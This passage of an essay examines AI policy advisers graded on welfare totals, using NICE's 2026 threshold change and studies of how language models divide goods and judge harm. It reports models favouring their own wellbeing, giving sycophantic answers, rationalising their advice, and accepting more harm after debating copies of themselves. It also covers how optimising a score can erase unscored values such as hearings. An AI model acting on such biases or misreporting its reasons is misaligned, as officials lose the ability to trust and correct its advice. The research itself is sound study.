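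Appeals work only for some complaints. If the adviser has recorded a resident at 8 when she is really at 3, officials can correct the entry and recalculate. If she argues that the council promised her a flat last year, none of the inputs changes, so the recommendation stays the same however good her argument is. Enforcement also has to come from outside the recommendation.

The conditions let officials dismiss an awkward argument by deciding that no fair-minded person would find it relevant. They also don't settle who should be in charge. An insurance company could publish good reasons, hear appeals and submit to a regulator even though no patient had elected its managers.

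### Why accuracy is not enough

In a democracy, public officials get their authority from elected legislators. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a government must treat citizens as equals in a way they can see, because people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests.

Political theorists have applied this idea to machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from past cases. They argue that efficiency cannot replace democratic legitimacy when public authorities use it. In their view, an official decision is legitimate only if it serves the aims the legislature has set, the reasons for it connect those aims to the facts of the case, and the people affected have access to those reasons.

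Speeding fines illustrate what it means for a reason to fit the case. Police may fine a driver if they measured her car going above the limit. They may not fine her on the grounds that she owns a sports car and sports car owners often speed, even if she was speeding. When a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the prediction is based largely on his resemblance to other people. Often nobody can trace how the system reached its prediction, and the company that sells it may keep the code secret.

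Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose human officials wrongly refuse a benefit to 1,000 of 10,000 applicants but explain each refusal, while a model wrongly refuses only 500 but explains none. If 600 of those 1,000 people spot the mistake and win on appeal, the officials end up with 400 errors, fewer than the model, so giving reasons also produces better results. But the theorists' objection would stand even if the model still made fewer errors after appeals, because applicants could not check whether the state had applied the law to them.

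They think governments can sometimes use such systems legitimately. A roadside camera that reads number plates, for example, takes over a step that police officers never had to explain. Even an opaque system can be legitimate, they argue, if the government decides openly and for stated reasons to introduce it, and if the bodies that hear appeals don't rely on it. The philosopher Seth Lazar likewise argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, according to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*.

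Unlike these systems, language models can write out reasons, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model arrived at its advice. If option A scores 50 points more than option B, training on a welfare total rewards the adviser for picking A. The adviser could then defend A as fair to taxpayers because officials find that argument persuasive. Human advisers rationalise too. Whether the adviser is a person or a model, the public is safer if an official has to adopt the reasons as her own and answer questions about them.

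### Someone who answers for the decision

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) turns this into a rule for governments. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the accountability principle, a specific person must answer for each decision a model contributes to and cannot pass that responsibility to the model.

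The other principles are meant to make this possible. Policymakers should choose the model and the data themselves instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and should remain able to do the work without the model. They should check its claims against original sources and look for groups it has left out. They should disclose how they used it, in more detail if it contributed to the substance of a policy than if it only corrected the grammar. Fourie and colleagues themselves disclose that a language model drafted their summary table and helped with research and editing.

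Naming an official as responsible for a decision achieves little if she has no time to understand it. An official who approves 300 recommendations in a 35-hour week has seven minutes for each. She can take the blame for a mistake, but she probably can't explain why the adviser recommended one scheme over another. Fourie and colleagues recognise this danger and write that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place.

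Fourie and colleagues propose these principles but don't test whether departments that follow them make better or more trusted decisions. They also say little about what a model has learned to favour. An official could check every source in a recommendation without finding out that the developers had trained the model to maximise QALYs. To stay in control of the advice, she would need to know the scoring rule and be able to ask for advice based on a different one.

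The principles also give no guidance on who should choose the numbers in a scoring rule. People in England recently argued publicly about one such number.

### Who sets NICE's threshold?

In April 2026, NICE raised its threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. This brought a medicine that costs £32,000 per QALY within the range, although its benefits and price had not changed.

NICE's old threshold range had not changed since 1999, despite inflation. According to POST, some researchers say it lacked a strong empirical basis, and industry bodies complained that it was increasingly hard for new treatments to meet. Until 2026, NICE was responsible for its own methods, and ministers had no power to tell it what threshold to use.

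The increase came out of trade negotiations. In December 2025 the UK agreed to spend more on medicines, and the United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* gives the spending commitment as a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. On 1 December, the day the government announced the higher range, NICE (2025) confirmed that it would apply the new figures once a change in regulations allowed it to.

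The government opened a public consultation on those regulations eight days later. It ran for five weeks and had three multiple-choice questions, with space for comments. NICE held a separate consultation in January on how to handle the change.

| Issue | Could the public comment? |
|---|---|
| How high the threshold should be | No question on it |
| Whether ministers should have power over it | No direct question |
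| Whether that power should cover only the standard threshold | Yes |
| Whether it should apply to all NICE guidance on health spending | Yes |
| Whether NICE should be free not to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction | Yes |
| How NICE should treat appraisals already under way | Yes, in NICE's own consultation |

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 complete responses. Fifty-seven percent disagreed that the power should cover only the standard threshold, but that figure is hard to interpret. Many who disagreed opposed the power altogether and had no other box to tick, while some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The answers on removing NICE's duty to consult were clearer, with 155 respondents (76%) opposed. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion,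 but large majorities of professionals, organisations and private individuals all opposed the change.

The government still removed the duty to consult when ministers direct a change. It also gave ministers power over the threshold, but only for NICE's standard appraisals of medicines and other technologies and its evaluations of treatments for very rare diseases. The government argued that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, which is for an elected government to decide. It added that NICE could not meaningfully consult on whether a figure set by ministers was right. The Department of Health and Social Care also wanted the threshold to take account of industrial policy, economic growth and investment. Ministers still may not tell NICE what to recommend about a particular medicine. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that the government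 should decide the level of spending in a tax-funded health service.

Parliament had little influence on the outcome. Ministers used a procedure under which regulations become law unless one of the Houses objects in time. The regulations came into force on 24 March, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). A week earlier, a Lords committee had found that the government gave too little information about what they were for and how they would work. In April a committee of both Houses reported that ministers had made "unusual or unexpected use" of their legal powers. Members of both Houses tabled motions against the regulations, but the period for objections ended on 27 April, and the motions lapsed two days later when the parliamentary session closed.

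### What the objections were about

Some critics accept that ministers should set the threshold but object to how they did it. OHE thinks elected representatives should arguably make the choice, since it involves priorities other than health. But it asks whether any evidence supported the new range, and warns that dropping consultation could weaken NICE's role in making rationing fair. Gene People, a charity for people with genetic conditions, supports "clear and accountable ministerial direction" in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), but expects the change alone to do little for people with rare diseases.

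Burkitt, a consultant, is more critical in *Who decides what your health is worth?*, although he welcomes the extra money for medicines and doesn't oppose the trade deal. He says the threshold is "not a bargaining chip" and complains that ministers can now move it without an evidence test, a consultation or published reasons. The government answers that public law still requires ministers to act fairly and reasonably, and that it intends to engage with interested parties "as appropriate". That leaves ministers to judge how much to consult. Burkitt says NICE once had a better forum for such questions, a Citizens' Council set up in 2002 to make social value judgements, but later abolished it.

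Others, including Dearden (2026) in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*, argue that the deal will harm thousands of NHS patients. They worry that money spent on expensive medicines will come out of other care. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, spending £3.2 million on a medicine at £32,000 per QALY gains 100 QALYs, while other patients lose about 246. The estimate is old and disputed, and the loss would be smaller if the Treasury paid for the medicines with new money. But an adviser graded on total QALYs and given the York figure would have recommended lowering the threshold.

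The government could reply that a QALY total leaves out the jobs and exports that the deal protects. It may be right, but it hasn't published a calculation that others can check. The official impact assessment, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), lists the net value to society as "N/A" in its summary. In September 2026, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to examine whether the deal offers value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

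Some patients have already gained. The same month, NICE approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu, which it had rejected two years earlier. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) attributes the decision to both the higher threshold and a new deal on the drug, so the threshold alone may not have been enough. Marshall's *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (2026) reports an estimate by the industry's trade body, the ABPI, that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold. The estimate doesn't subtract anyone who loses other care.

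Just Treatment, a patients' group, announced on 3 June in *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026) that it and Global Justice Now had filed for judicial review and were waiting for permission to proceed. A judge could find that ministers used their powers unlawfully, but would not normally decide whether £35,000 is too much to pay for a year of healthy life.

The government met Daniels and Sabin's conditions only moderately well. It published general reasons for giving ministers control, but said much less about why the range should be £25,000 to £35,000. Fair-minded people could disagree about whether lower tariffs are a relevant reason for changing what the health service pays for. Courts and auditors provide some scrutiny, but mostly after decisions are made. Ministers do have one advantage over NICE and any AI developer, because voters can remove them.

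The threshold was also a political choice before 2026. An unelected body made it, and because the number rarely changed, it was easy to mistake for a technical fact. A developer makes the same kind of choice when writing £30,000 into an adviser's scoring rule, or when picking an equity weight, a neutral point or the number of years over which to count benefits. Evidence can inform these choices, but someone still has to make them, and the resulting score is not evidence that the developer had the authority to do so.

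### Should we judge procedures by their results?

Some philosophers think this gives procedures too much weight. Richard Arneson holds an instrumental view of democracy, on which a system of government is justified only if it leads to better results over time than the feasible alternatives. He thinks nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, because political power is power over other people. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer, which people should replace if they find a better tool. Brennan also thinks citizens have a complaint when ignorant voters choose their government, similar to the strong complaint a defendant would have against a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it.

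Neither philosopher's argument is about AI, but both could support giving it a larger role. If an AI adviser's policies reliably led to fewer deaths and less poverty than those ministers choose, an instrumentalist would want a good reason for letting ministers ignore its advice. People also want more than fairness from a procedure. Drawing policies out of a hat would give every citizen's favourite an equal chance, but hardly anyone would want to live under that system.

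An instrumentalist still has to say which results count, and doesn't have to choose total welfare. Arneson cares about whether people's moral rights are fulfilled, so he could reject option C despite its score of 840. Nor can people use results to settle a dispute about how to judge those results. Anyone who wants to know whether the NICE deal worked must first decide how many lost QALYs a given amount of export income is worth.

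Instrumentalists can answer that a standard may be correct even though people disagree about it. That is true, but as the philosopher David Estlund argues about experts in general, being right doesn't entitle someone to impose their view on others. It's also hard in practice to know who is right. A government that faces elections and a free press is more likely to hear about its mistakes, and Sen has used this to explain why functioning democracies avoid famines. So even an instrumentalist has reason to keep ministers accountable, at least until the adviser has a long record that others can check.

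### Counting fair treatment as welfare

Another way to defend totals is to include the value of a fair process in the score. Economists call the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its outcome, procedural utility. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for it in Switzerland, whose cantons differ in how easily citizens can call referendums. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents, people in cantons with stronger referendum rights reported being happier.

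That could mean that referendums lead to better policies. To separate the two explanations, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same cantonal policies but cannot vote in the referendums. The foreigners' satisfaction rose less, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having the right to take part. But David Dorn and colleagues found no robust link between referendums and satisfaction in later Swiss data after allowing for cultural differences between cantons.

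Suppose the effect is real, and an open consultation on option B would raise every resident's life satisfaction by 0.06 points for the year. For 1,000 people, that adds 60 WELLBYs and brings option B's score to 460, above that of option A, which officials would impose without consulting anyone. An adviser graded on a total that includes this effect would have a reason to recommend the consultation, which would seem to answer the objection that totals ignore process.

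But the 60 points measure how people feel about the process, and those feelings can be mistaken. If officials chose the policy in advance, held the same meetings and threw away the comments, residents who never found out would be just as satisfied. The sham would score as well as the real consultation, or better if it saved time. An adviser would also drop the consultation whenever something else added more than 60 points, such as a street festival that raised everyone's satisfaction by 0.07. Residents could enjoy the festival and still reasonably ask why nobody had consulted them.

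## Do current AI systems favour totals over fairness?

A government that wants an AI adviser will probably start with a general-purpose language model rather than build its own. Even if nobody has told such a model to maximise welfare, it may have learned to favour totals from its training text and feedback. Researchers have tested for this by having models hand out jobs, goods and medical care, and by asking them when it is right to harm one person to help several.

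The results are mixed. When models divide things among other people, they often produce unequal divisions with high totals. In some medical cases they prefer equal shares, and changing the question can reverse the answer.

### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each play the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigned maths problems and factual questions to 12 workers, played by smaller language models. Workers earned a commission for each task they were given, whether or not they answered correctly. If an answer was wrong, the mayor could give the task to another worker.

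Each of the 63 simulations had 50 tasks. Some workers were more accurate or cheaper to run than others, and the researchers grouped the tasks so that the same workers kept their advantage throughout a simulation. A mayor who kept choosing these workers got more correct answers for the money but left the others with little work. After every assignment, the mayor saw each worker's record, the return so far (correct answers divided by computing cost) and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything).

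The equality score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If five of the 12 workers shared all the tasks equally and the other seven got none, the score would be 5/12, or about 0.42. The overall score multiplies equality by the return in each simulation, so a mayor needs both to score well.

| Who assigned the tasks | Equality | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best overall) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
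| Kimi-K2 (most equal) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High (least equal) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Every model spread the work less evenly than random choice did, although the models had instructions to make assignments both fair and efficient. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default. They kept that conclusion in the version they published in July 2026, but its abstract no longer describes the inequality as severe.

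The simple rules in the table cast doubt on this reading. If the models were maximising the return, they did it badly, since the rule that favoured the best performers got a return about 75% higher than any model's. The rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest beat all 20 models on the overall score, and 15 of the models did worse than random choice. Compared with that equal-shares rule, GPT-5-High produced less than half the equality and a slightly higher return, and Grok 4 did worse on both measures.

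Part of the explanation is that some models relied more on workers' credentials than on their results. Each model, acting as mayor, began with a table of the workers' scores on standard tests. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with the returns workers produced. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. A mayor who keeps choosing workers for their test scores, regardless of the returns they produce, creates inequality without maximising total returns.

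### Output is not welfare

Even a mayor who did maximise the return would not necessarily be a utilitarian, because the return counts correct answers and a utilitarian adds up how well people's lives go. The benchmark uses tasks as the measure of workers' welfare, since each one brings a commission. A task solved at the first attempt pays one commission and a task that takes three attempts pays three, so by this measure a mayor would maximise the workers' total welfare by choosing people who are likely to fail.

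A more realistic utilitarian would also count what the town gains from correct answers, and would recognise that a tenth commission probably does a worker less good than a first, which favours spreading the work. The benchmark is therefore closer to scoring a policy by GDP than by WELLBYs, and it gives better evidence about how models trade output against equal opportunities than about whether they would choose option C, the eviction.

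The models' behaviour was also easy to change. Shi and colleagues tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of them. Promising a reward for equal assignments or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Evidence-based appeals to social norms raised equality by 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat, with its equality score rising from 0.48 to 0.70. The models' preference is hardly a settled moral view if one sentence can shift it that far, although most of them still assigned work quite unequally afterwards.

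Shorter answers usually made the assignments less equal. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of explanation, for example, lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. The researchers take this to mean that models become more utilitarian when they think less. But in their detailed results for nine models, the return rose for five and fell for four, so shorter answers did not reliably increase output.

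All 20 models date from 2025, so the results don't show how later models behave. The results are still a reason to test a model before letting it allocate anything.

### Dividing goods among other people

Other researchers have given models problems that specify exactly how much each person would gain. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, took ten problems from an earlier study of human volunteers. They asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to share out a few items, and repeated each question 100 times.

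One problem has three people, three items and five units of money. The table shows how much each person values each item, with names added.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Bob | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carol | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The total is largest when each item goes to the person who values it most. Carol then gets items 1 and 3, Bob gets item 2, and the total including the money is 140, but Ann gets no items. The alternative is to give item 1 to Ann, item 2 and the money to Bob, and item 3 to Carol. Everyone then has 45, for a total of 135.

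Perfect equality lowers the total by only five points here, and 55% of the human volunteers proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. In another problem, in which the perfectly equal division had no other advantage, about a third of the volunteers chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

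A further test suggests that indifference to equality doesn't explain these results for two of the models. When Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

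GPT-4o and Claude apparently recognised an equal division as fair but failed to find it themselves. Their explanations show that they often assigned items one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly, without comparing the final shares. This method can produce high totals even if a model doesn't favour totals over fairness. Officials could therefore get less equal proposals by asking an AI to invent policies than by asking it to choose from a list.

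Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test with thousands of randomly generated problems. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly, without defining "fairly". On average, the models reached between 92% and 94% of the largest possible total.

Cookson and colleagues measured fairness by checking whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own, even without the item they most wanted from it. A division scores 100% if nobody would. If Bob values his own share at 30 and Ann's share, without the item he most wants, at 100, the division scores at most 30%. The three models averaged between 17% and 36%.

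A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's gains, instead of their sum, scored 100% for fairness and reached 86% of the largest possible total. Maximising the product avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing. The models came six to eight percentage points closer to the largest total than the algorithm did, but lost most of its fairness.

The researchers had told the models to return only the answer, with no reasoning, which may have encouraged shortcuts. The models also did better on real problems from Spliddit, a website that people use to divide goods. But a misunderstanding of the word "fair" doesn't fully explain why the models leaned towards totals. When Cookson and colleagues defined fairness as the envy condition, the models came closer to meeting it, though they still drifted towards the larger total as the conflict between the two grew. GPT-4o and Gemini stopped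 drifting only when the prompt presented the condition as a pure maths problem and didn't mention fairness or sharing, and Claude favoured the total even then.

### Equal shares in medicine, and a model's own share

Medical cases have produced nearly the opposite result. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on cases where principles of medical ethics conflict, such as justice and benefit to the patient. Justice had the highest win rate of any principle in every model, ranging from 57% to 70%. The models most often took justice to mean distributing resources equally, and less often giving more to people with greater needs or producing the most benefit overall.

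Equal distribution can be a poor kind of fairness. Giving ten patients £10,000 each may treat nine who have a mild illness and do nothing for the tenth, whose drug costs £100,000. In the invented region, a model that favours equal shares might reject option B, which spends everything on the 100 worst-off people. So a model that doesn't favour totals can still neglect the people that critics of totals worry about.

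*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined how models judge a share that they themselves receive. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. The researchers compared each model's 1,500 answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same problems. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.6-Terra.

The models were less likely than people to find their own share acceptable. Among participants who could see how all the treasure was divided, people did so 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. More advanced models weren't closer to human judgement. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a small open model.

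Some participants could swap their share for another pirate's. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, people took it less than half the time and every model took it more than 80% of the time. But most models never accepted a swap that left them worse off and another pirate better off, though a substantial minority of people did. A pirate who wanted the largest total would accept such a swap whenever the other pirate gained more than she lost. The models' choices in this role therefore look more self-interested than utilitarian.

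An adviser normally has no share of its own, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6-Terra would rank the region's four policies. They are more relevant if each department sends its own AI to negotiate over a budget. Han and colleagues warn that agents with very strict standards could block a compromise that the people they represent would have accepted.

### Harming one person to help many

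Option C harms ten people so that 890 can gain. Experiments on this kind of choice usually use scenarios in which people die. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man in front of it. A utilitarian who looks only at the number of deaths treats the two cases alike, but most people are much more reluctant to push the man.

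A 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model designed to reason before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers to both problems than GPT-4o. This raised the question of whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. A follow-up, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), tested four OpenAI models with many versions of the questions. It found that GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian in the tram case mainly because the wording "Should I...?" triggered a safety refusal. When asked whether diverting the tram was morally permissible, all four models usually said it was.

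The footbridge results fit the original suggestion somewhat better. Reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers across the different wordings, but they also often refused to answer or rejected pushing the man. A refusal does not necessarily express a moral position. For example, an adviser that refuses to discuss evictions when an official asks "Should I evict them?" might defend the policy when the same official asks for an ethical assessment.

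Discussion between models can also change their answers. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave new ratings.

After discussion, all six models were more accepting of directly harming one person to benefit others. The odds of a higher acceptability rating rose by about 80% across the models, with the largest increase, about fivefold, for Gemma 3. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

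Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences, while Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the models' shift. They used a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking, willingness to harm people for a good cause and equal concern for everybody. Five of the six models became more willing to harm. Scores for equal concern fell in most models, although the researchers report a rise when they pool all the models. A model that accepts more harm without showing more concern for everybody is a poor example of a utilitarian.

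In these experiments, models were more willing to approve of harm when they debated copies of themselves. Officials who used such a debate as a safeguard when considering option C could therefore end up with weaker protection. Keshmirian and colleagues tested only copies of the same model, so groups of different models might behave differently.

### Exchange rates between lives

A plain sum gives the same weight to everyone's welfare. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers tested whether models do this. They made each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, which included different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve to the choices:

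utility of *N* lives in a country = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are numbers that make the curve match the model's choices for that country. Two outcomes with the same utility are equally good. If *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

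By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In comparisons of quality-adjusted life-years, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such a model may deny having any preference between countries if asked directly.

These exchange rates conflict with adding up welfare as much as with fairness. The curve also differs from a sum because it gives the step from 10 lives to 100 the same value as the step from 100 to 1,000, whereas a sum would count the larger step ten times as much. If GPT-4o's choices follow this curve, it values large numbers of lives less than a utilitarian would.

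There are two reasons to treat the figures with some caution. The exchange rate stays at ten to one only if *a* is the same for both countries. If *a* were 1.2 times as large for Japan as for the United States, one Japanese life would still equal ten American lives, but ten Japanese lives would equal about 158. The method also requires a model to pick one group even if it would rate two groups as equally important if that were an option, so even a slight but consistent tendency to pick one group shows up as a ranking.

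It is also unclear how much these preferences affect ordinary advice. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time. That leaves many answers the utilities don't explain, but the match is frequent enough that officials have good reason to swap the names of places in a policy problem and see whether the recommendation changes.

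### The same model can give different answers

If a model had a stable view about totals, researchers should find the same view wherever they start looking. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tested this with choices between relief plans after a disaster. They assumed that a model ranks plans by a formula with one unknown number, *p*, which shows how much extra weight it gives to the largest losses. For two groups of equal size, the formula is

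overall loss = (½ × first group's loss^*p* + ½ × second group's loss^*p*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this measure is the average loss, so the model ranks plans as a utilitarian would. As *p* grows without limit, only the worse-off group's loss matters. Suppose both groups lose 4 under the first plan, while under the second one group loses 7 and the other loses nothing. The average losses are 4 and 3.5, so a utilitarian picks the second plan. A model with *p* above about 1.24 picks the first. Each choice therefore rules out some values of *p*, and on average ten questions or fewer were enough to find the model's *p*.

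For the same disaster, all four models came out as nearly utilitarian when the search started from *p* = 1, but tended to give more weight to the worst-off group when it started from the other end. A single estimate of *p* would therefore have been misleading. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to want, because the early questions may hint at the expected answer.

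A model can also give answers that favour opposite policies if officials ask about them separately. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes an example about library funding. When the question was about ensuring equal access for every branch, the answer praised the decision for promoting social justice. When the question was about sending the money to the busiest branches, the answer was that this could be justified on utilitarian grounds, though treating all branches alike would be more equitable. An official who had already chosen either policy could easily get an answer that supported it.

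Some evidence suggests that models are more consistent than this. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reworded its questions in five ways. The models' scores on a questionnaire about their own values varied by 9.3% of the average, but their decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%.

The two findings are compatible if models' answers change little when a question is reworded but a lot when the question itself changes. Han and colleagues found evidence for this in the reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total value. When they saw all the shares and had to decide whether to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees made little difference.

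When officials ask an AI system which policy does the most good, which is fairest, or whether a particular policy is acceptable, each question may in effect call for a different standard. Officials could test for this by asking the system to state its standard along with its recommendation, and by checking whether the recommendation changes when they switch from one question to another.

### Training on a total

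None of these experiments trained a model on a welfare total. They show how models behave before anyone gives them that goal, and training could change the behaviour completely.

Suppose an untrained adviser recommends option B in 70% of its answers, A in 20% and C in 10%. Its developers then reward each answer with the change in WELLBYs that the recommended policy would produce. The average reward is (0.7 × 400) + (0.2 × 450) + (0.1 × 840) = 454. A common training method makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Only option C is above average, so the adviser starts to recommend C, which involves evictions, more often. An adviser could therefore pass every fairness test before this training and fail them afterwards.

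There is some evidence that training can shift a model's apparent values. *Utility Engineering* reports that training moved a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly and reduced its political bias. But training doesn't always teach what developers intend. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's fairness judgements. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common human answer, without learning to tell fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3 became much less accurate on questions about swapping. Training on WELLBYs might likewise teach an adviser a narrow habit that fits the training examples, rather than a general commitment to maximising welfare.

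*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives a theoretical result about what happens if the training does work. It considers a person who values several things and an AI whose score includes only some of them. It assumes that all these things draw on shared resources, so once these are used up, more of one thing means less of another. The AI keeps making changes that raise its score until none is left. The paper proves that if this process settles down, everything missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level.

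Suppose a region has £10 million a year to divide between programmes that raise life satisfaction and hearings at which residents can challenge official decisions. Residents value each at the square root of the amount spent on it, in millions of pounds. The adviser's score counts only the programmes.

| Spent on programmes | Spent on hearings | Adviser's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
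| £2 million | £8 million | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| £5 million | £5 million | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| £8 million | £2 million | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| £10 million | £0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the score and the value to residents rise together, because the region was spending too little on programmes. Developers who checked the results halfway through would conclude that the score worked well. Once spending passes £5 million, every further increase in the score makes residents worse off, but the adviser keeps raising the score until it has abolished the hearings.

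In this example, residents end up with less than they started with, but the omission alone does not guarantee that result. If they cared very little about hearings, the money saved could be worth more to them than what they lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the overall loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, the missing things must be able to fall very far, and no achievable gain in the others can make up for it. Many people think of rights this way, but a utilitarian who believes the total already includes everything that matters will deny that anything is missing.

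The assumption about shared resources is realistic for some of the things a welfare total leaves out. One example is the ten residents' consent in option C, since negotiating with them delays the project's benefits. Other omitted things may not compete with welfare in this way. If being consulted makes people more satisfied, consultation adds to the total and so has some protection, but a sham consultation that people believe is real adds just as much.

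The result also assumes that the AI can keep adjusting the world until its score stops rising. An adviser that picks from four fixed policies may choose badly, but it can't keep searching for new ways to save money on hearings. The risk grows when officials ask an adviser to design policies, and they adopt most of its proposals and then ask for more. Human approval slows this only if the officials notice what is being lost and care about it more than about the score.

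Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the AI keep everything outside the score at its current level, which in the example would mean spending at least £8 million on hearings. This would protect hearings but also prevent the useful early shift towards programmes. The other is to let people revise the score as they see the results. Residents could then add hearings to the score when spending reached £5 million each on hearings and programmes, before the losses began. Revision works only if people can see the harm in time and still have the power to change the score.

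Researchers could test the prediction about AI advisers more directly by training one copy of a model on forecast welfare totals and another to match human reviewers' recommendations, as in the Cardiff test of reports on public services. They would then give both copies and the untrained model new problems in which the policy with the largest total seriously harms a few people. If the first copy recommended such policies more often than the other two, that would be good evidence that the scoring rule had changed the advice.

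## Can rights and minimum standards be set as limits on the score?

Developers who want to train an adviser on a welfare total, but don't want it to recommend evictions, can limit its choice of policies. The adviser first discards any policy that breaches a right on a fixed list or leaves someone below a minimum level of welfare, called a floor. It then recommends the remaining policy with the largest total. Mathematicians call this constrained maximisation, and each right or floor is a limit.

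Suppose the region's list contains one right, that officials may not evict people without their consent, and one minimum standard, that nobody may end the year below 4.

| Option | Change in WELLBYs | Respects the right? | Lowest level afterwards | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +450 | Yes | 3 | No |
| B | +400 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| C | +840 | No | 3 | No |
| D | +700 | Yes | 3 | No |

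If the list contains only the right, that rules out C and the adviser recommends D, which helps nobody who already lives in the region. Adding the floor of 4 also rules out A and D, because both leave 100 people at 3. Only B remains, so the adviser recommends it whatever its total. If the floor were 3, the adviser would recommend D again.

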